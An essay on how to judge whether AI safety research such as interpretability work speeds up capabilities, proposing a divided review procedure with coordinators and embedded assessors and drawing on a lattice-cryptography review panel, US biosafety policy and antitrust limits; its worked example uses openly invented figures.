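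It is much less clear how much of this would have happened without the work on induction heads. Gu and his colleagues developed the state space models that H3 builds on in 2020 and 2021, before Anthropic's paper came out, and researchers had used associative recall as a test since at least 2014. Anthropic's paper gave the H3 team a clear account of what attention does well and a test for it. Without the paper, the team might have found the same weakness a few months later with the older test, or might have spent those months improving something else. H3's descendants now matter more than sceptics expected, but how much credit interpretability deserves is as uncertain as it was in 2022.

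### What each judge could have known about induction heads

| Judge | What they could have known | Where they would probably have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | The paper explained existing models and improved no test scores | Adoption, by a team working on a different architecture |
| Funder | A plan to study how models learn from context | Adoption, since the plan contained no method for a developer to copy |
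| Company | Whether the finding helped the company's own transformers | Adoption, because the finding proved useful outside transformers |
| Peer reviewer of H3 | H3's results on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters | Scale, in either direction |

The authors and Anthropic could have measured the side effect correctly and found none, because there was no new model to test. A before-and-after comparison of general scores cannot detect an idea that helps someone else design a better model. Anthropic's private baseline would not have helped much either, since the finding turned out to be useful for an architecture that could compete with the transformer. A reviewer would have had to know that state space models were poor at recall, and that a group at Stanford was trying to fix this, to foresee that use.

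An outside funder that also supported work on new architectures might have known this, but safety funders had little time to investigate such things. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers sixteen months of grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety among other causes. The fund paid out 327 grants and accepted 37.4% of applications, which implies about 55 applications a month. Reviewing its grants afterward is also harder because 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish a report on their grants.

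Anthropic published the interpretability paper on its own website without conference review, so peer reviewers could not affect it before release. H3 went to ICLR, where reviewers could see both the new architecture and the credit to Anthropic. By then the finding had been public for months, and the reviewers had good reason to count a faster architecture in H3's favour.

The H3 team was best placed to estimate the acceleration, but none of the four judges was on it. The team knew which ideas they had tried before reading Anthropic's paper, and whether they were already close to finding the weakness themselves. Readers can't tell from an acknowledgement how long the work would have taken without help. A researcher could have asked the H3 team in early 2023, while they still remembered.

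## How to divide the judgment among reviewers

In early 2023 nobody was responsible for asking the H3 team how much Anthropic's paper had helped them. A better arrangement would assign each of the four questions to a particular party, specify what evidence that party should produce, and have someone else check that evidence.

### Who answers which question

| Question | Judge | Evidence required | Who checks |
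|---|---|---|---|
| Does the method raise general capabilities? | The authors | General test scores with and without the method, after equal effort on tuning both models | A peer reviewer, who can ask an outside laboratory to rerun the comparison |
| Is it new to the leading developers? | A reviewer inside each developer | Dated internal records of the same method or an equivalent | An outside assessor who can read those records |
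| Would it still work at full scale, and would developers adopt it? | Engineers at a developer that has tried it | Results at several model sizes, using the developer's current methods | The same assessor |
| How soon would others have found it? | The funder | Similar proposals, papers and unfinished projects, all with dates | A researcher from a competing group |

The funder may seem an odd choice for the last question, but it sees proposals from many groups.

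A coordinator also has to send out the questions and collect the answers. A small office could do this if it takes no money from AI companies. A government AI safety institute could host it, or several foundations could share the cost. The coordinator publishes the four answers side by side and does not combine them into a score, because they have no common unit. The authors and their employers still decide whether to publish the paper.

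The procedure has to start before the authors post a preprint. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a group can still release a result it has held back, but cannot take back one it has released. A funder can write this timing into the grant agreement for a university paper, and an employer can require it for a paper by company staff. Nobody can impose it on academics without outside funding, so they would have to volunteer.

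### An invented paper goes through the procedure

Suppose the draft of the invented truthfulness paper has to go to the coordinator before it is posted. All the figures in this example are made up.

The authors report that general scores rose from 61 to 64. The peer reviewer says that they tuned the original model badly and that it scored 63 when she trained it herself. The authors reply that they used the recommended settings. The coordinator then gets both sides to sign a test plan, under which an outside laboratory will run 40 tuning trials for each model, use three random seeds and test both models on the same 10,000 questions. The original model scores 62.4 and the modified one 64.2, a gain of 1.8 points. Both sides accept the result because they agreed to the plan before they knew whom it would favour. The drop in false answers also shrinks, from 12 points to 9, because better tuning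 made the original model more truthful too.

The coordinator then asks five leading developers, each of which hosts an outside assessor, whether the method is new to them. The company that employs one of the authors says it has used the method for a year. Its assessor finds dated notes on a trick that uses similar data at a later stage of training, but doubts that it is the same method. To settle this, the company's engineers add the university's version to their current recipe on a small model. The score changes by 0.1 points, well within random variation, so the assessor concludes that the method offers this company nothing new. Two other developers have an equivalent, one has nothing like it, and one declines to answer.

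For the question about scale, the first company has logs from tests of its own version at three model sizes. The saving in computing power fell from 5% on the smallest model to 3% on the largest. The company does not want to publish these figures, so the assessor reports a saving of 1–5%. That is worth two to ten days to a developer that lacks the method and adopts it at once, by the same calculation that valued a 10% saving at 19 days.

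The last question is how soon someone else would have published the method, and no training run can answer it. The foundation received two similar proposals in the past year and estimates six months at most. A researcher from a competing group says two years, because both proposals were vague and neither got funding. Waiting won't show who is right, because once the paper is out, nobody has a reason to discover the method independently. The coordinator publishes both estimates with the paper and, in the same week, asks the two groups that sent the proposals for their dated notes. One group had given up in the spring, but the other has a four-month-old prototype and half a draft, so the coordinator revises the estimate to about six months and keeps the dissenting view on record.

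### Outsiders inside the companies

The second and third answers depend on assessors who can read a company's records, and few outsiders have had that access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

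*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside checks on developers' safety and security claims. They range from time-limited audits to continuous verification meant to withstand deception. If a company is honest, a question about novelty needs only a short check, since an assessor with a search tool might find a dated note in an afternoon. Ruling out that the company has hidden the note would take a check much closer to the highest level.

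*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposed placing assessors inside companies. An embedded assessor would suit this procedure well. METR's study of Anthropic took months, whereas an assessor already working inside the company would know where to find the training notes when a draft arrives. The assessor could also look up a method without telling anyone there which paper prompted the search.

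The main danger is that assessors come to share their hosts' views. An assessor who eats lunch with the training team every day may find it awkward to question its claims. Moving assessors to another company every year or two would reduce this danger, but would also give each assessor several competitors' secrets.

Who employs the assessors also affects their independence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for evaluating frontier models that assumes a new industry of private assessors. The paper argues that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Private assessors would depend on repeat business from the few companies they assess.

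### Review boards made up of staff

In 2023, Wasil and colleagues recommended that AI companies set up Catastrophic Risk Review Boards, with members from their safety and security teams. Staff would complete a questionnaire on catastrophic risks before the company published research or shared a model. Wasil and colleagues consider races between developers one cause of such risks, so a board could reasonably ask whether a paper would speed up a competitor.

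A board of insiders can see the company's methods, which makes it a good candidate to answer the second question in the table. But safety and security staff may not know how the company trains its largest models, so the board would need a member from the training team. Because the board would share the company's commercial interests, someone outside the company would still have to check its answers.

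Wasil and colleagues also suggest that companies store findings in private, time-stamped repositories. A company that claimed to have used a method for a year would then need to show the assessor a record from a year ago. This protects only against a false "yes", because a company that wanted to falsely answer "no" could withhold the record, and the assessor would have to find it.

### The cryptography panel

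A recent case in cryptography shows how outsiders can judge a company's unpublished research. An internal Anthropic model produced new results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic shared the results with several members of the group on 16 November. The group published its assessment on 30 November, the day Anthropic released its papers.

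Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, gives the fullest account of the panel's origin. It is reported in Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of another outlet's article. Drake says Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa, of the Swiss university EPFL, started the initiative to coordinate AI companies, academics and NIST, the US standards agency. About 20 lattice specialists met at MIT, he says, and Anthropic then distributed roughly 26 results.

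The Cryptography Incident Review Group lists 21 members on its website but does not explain who selected them. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group on social media and later stressed that it was independent of the company. Otto also notes that the group does not specify on its website how it chooses cases or whether it has formal authority. Anthropic therefore does not seem to have appointed the group's members, but it did decide what to show them.

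The panel was most useful in working out what a theoretical result meant in practice. The advantage of Anthropic's attack grows with the size of certain blocks in the encryption. The panel pointed out that the two current standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep those blocks at a fixed size and gain strength by adding more of them. It estimated that using the attack to break even the weakest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. Someone judging an AI method has a similar task when they must estimate its effect at full scale from an effect measured on small models.

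On some points the panel could only repeat what Anthropic had told it. In its statement, the panel reports that the company "said it found no improvement" in attacks that use ordinary computers. An outsider needs to know how hard the company tried to judge how much this means. The panel therefore asked AI companies to share what they had attempted, which systems had resisted and how much effort each had taken.

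A panel also cannot assess results it never sees. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that official warnings about encryption that week came from other, unpublished discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic. An embedded assessor might at least learn that such work existed.

Rumours spread before the papers were published, which Drake attributes to accidental leaks. He thinks that the review circle was too large and should not have relied on the workplace chat service Slack. He says that Anthropic planned to publish on 25 November, then on 27 November, and published on 30 November. Before the papers came out, people claimed on social media that RSA, a widely used older form of encryption, was broken. This was false, as Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if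 but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, says that announcing the panel also added to the speculation.

A leak about an AI training method could do more direct harm, because a one-sentence hint might be enough for a developer to try it. A panel on capability side effects should therefore be much smaller, perhaps three people per paper. It should also be set up before a sensational case arises. If it meets every month, outsiders can't infer anything from seeing it meet.

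Even a distinguished panel may not end the argument. *앤트로픽 연구 공개가 두 번 밀린 사연* (채, 2026) reports that the day after the panel's statement, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase still said Anthropic's results needed independent review. The panel had called its own assessment initial.

### How biology divides the work

US policy on dangerous biological research already divides a judgment among several parties. A federal policy published in May 2024 covers research on listed pathogens and toxins that could have certain harmful results, such as making a pathogen more virulent. It also covers research that could create or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

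The investigator makes the first assessment when proposing the work and has to keep watching for such results as the work proceeds. A review body at the investigator's institution then checks the assessment and helps draw up a plan for limiting the risks. The agency that funds the research reviews the plan and decides whether the work can go ahead under it. The plan can also cover how the researchers communicate their findings.

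The procedure for AI papers could adopt two features of this arrangement. First, the investigator knows the experiment best but never makes the final decision. Second, a list of agents and results determines when researchers have to ask for a review, so most biologists never need one. AI has no comparable list, and "raises general test scores" is a much vaguer criterion than the name of a virus.

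The funder's role is harder to copy. A federal agency can refuse to pay for research, and a university that breaks the rules risks losing other grants. AI companies pay for their own research, so no outside funder has that power over them. Judging whether an AI result is new also requires knowing what competing laboratories keep secret, which biology's three judges don't need to know.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Officials worked out the division of roles in detail, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

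### Asking a company what it already uses

A coordinator who asks a developer whether it uses an unpublished method reveals the method by asking. Adding nine published methods to the question would not hide it, because the developer would recognise those nine and study the tenth. An assessor can avoid this problem by searching the developer's records instead, provided that the developer cannot see the searches. If the authors have already posted a preprint, asking the developer reveals nothing new, but the answer comes too late to affect their decision to publish.

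The answer may also be self-serving. Whether a company already uses the method or has just learned of it from the question, it would prefer its competitors not to get the method. Answering "no, this is new" serves that preference by making the paper look more dangerous. "Yes" is therefore the more credible answer to a question about an outsider's paper, and the assessor should spend most of the available time checking "no".

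The incentives change when the company wants the paper published, for example because its staff helped write it. The company then benefits from answering "Yes, we have used this for a year," so the assessor in the invented example was right to look for dated notes and ask for an experiment.

Companies can also delay their answers. A deadline keeps them from holding up a paper indefinitely, but the Institute for Security and Technology identifies a weakness in the evaluation proposal's deadline. Developers may release a model if the government evaluator has not finished in time, so the requirement's strength depends on the evaluator's capacity. For papers, the coordinator could publish on time and record that a company gave no answer. In the invented example, the estimate for that company would then run from zero to ten days.

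### Judges with ties to the companies

Four of the cryptography panel's 21 members list a company among their affiliations, although all serve in a personal capacity. One of them, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, helped design both standards that the new attack targets. His knowledge makes him valuable on the panel, but his reputation is tied to those standards. Without anyone in his position, the panel would have understood the attack less well.

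A panel on AI methods would face a harder problem, because an assessor who had read five developers' training notes would be a very attractive recruit for any of them. Barring assessors from joining a competitor for a year would help, since many methods lose much of their value in that time, but it would also discourage good people from applying unless the job paid well.

A simpler protection is to limit what each person sees. Each assessor reads one company's records and passes on only "yes", "no" or "no answer", with a rough figure for scale. The coordinator sees all the answers but none of the methods behind them. But nobody can compare two companies' versions, so assessors may use different standards for what counts as an equivalent. They could reduce this inconsistency by first practising on the same few published methods.

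Reviewers who judge novelty would need broader conflict-of-interest rules than Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for controlled review at NeurIPS, because competitors who had no part in the paper also have a stake in the judgment.

### Antitrust limits on joint review

The most direct way to find out whether a method is new would be to have reviewers from all the leading developers meet to discuss it. They would probably know within an hour. But US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a meeting where they exchange technical secrets and discuss which research to hold back could be evidence of such an agreement.

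Companies have reason to worry about antitrust law. In September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had entered an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. The allegation is unproven, but the suit shows that even public statements can lead to litigation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted that November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

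A procedure that needs an exemption may therefore be delayed for a long time. Sending separate answers to a neutral coordinator is safer than holding a meeting, but it does not remove the legal risk. The coordinator should publish estimates and never recommend that companies hold a paper back, because several competitors following the same recommendation could look like an agreement. Each company should also decide for itself whether to publish, without learning the others' plans.

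Old guidance suggests how to share information carefully. In 1996 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission described surveys among health-care providers that they would not normally challenge. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to draw on at least five providers, with none supplying more than a quarter of the data. Other industries relied on the same rules until the agencies withdrew them in 2023. Five AI developers would barely have met the minimum, and reviewers judging a new paper cannot wait three months for the data.

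With so few companies, even a total reveals information about individual companies. If the coordinator announced that exactly one of the five used a method, that company would learn that the other four did not. In the invented example, the coordinator should state publicly only that most of the developers that answered already have the method or an equivalent.

### Which papers deserve the full procedure

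Judging the invented paper might take about 60 hours of other people's time. The outside laboratory would spend 20 hours on the rerun, the five assessors four hours each, and the coordinator and the funder ten hours each. At that rate, judging 1,000 safety papers a year would take 60,000 hours, or about 35 people working full time. Most of that work would be wasted on papers that don't appreciably advance capabilities.

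Every paper that proposes a training method should include the comparison with and without it, which AI agents can increasingly run at little cost even though AI models are poor at judging proposals by opinion alone. A paper should go on to the other three questions if it meets all of these conditions:

- The comparison shows a gain in general scores that chance cannot easily explain, or the work makes training or running a model cheaper.
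- A developer could use the method without years of further research.
- The authors have not yet made it public.

The second part of the first condition is meant to catch by-products like the faster text generation behind *Jiminy Cricket*. If 60 of the 1,000 papers qualify, the full procedure takes 3,600 hours, or about a year of full-time work for two people.

These conditions would have missed the induction heads paper, but sending every interpretability paper through the full procedure would overload the reviewers. Checking a sample later would be a less laborious safeguard. Two years after publication, the coordinator could pick 50 of the 940 other papers at random and ask the researchers who built on them what they used and how long their work would have taken without it.

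If none of the 50 had a sizeable side effect, the true share among the 940 would probably be below 6%. Up to 56 papers a year could still have one, nearly as many as the procedure examines.
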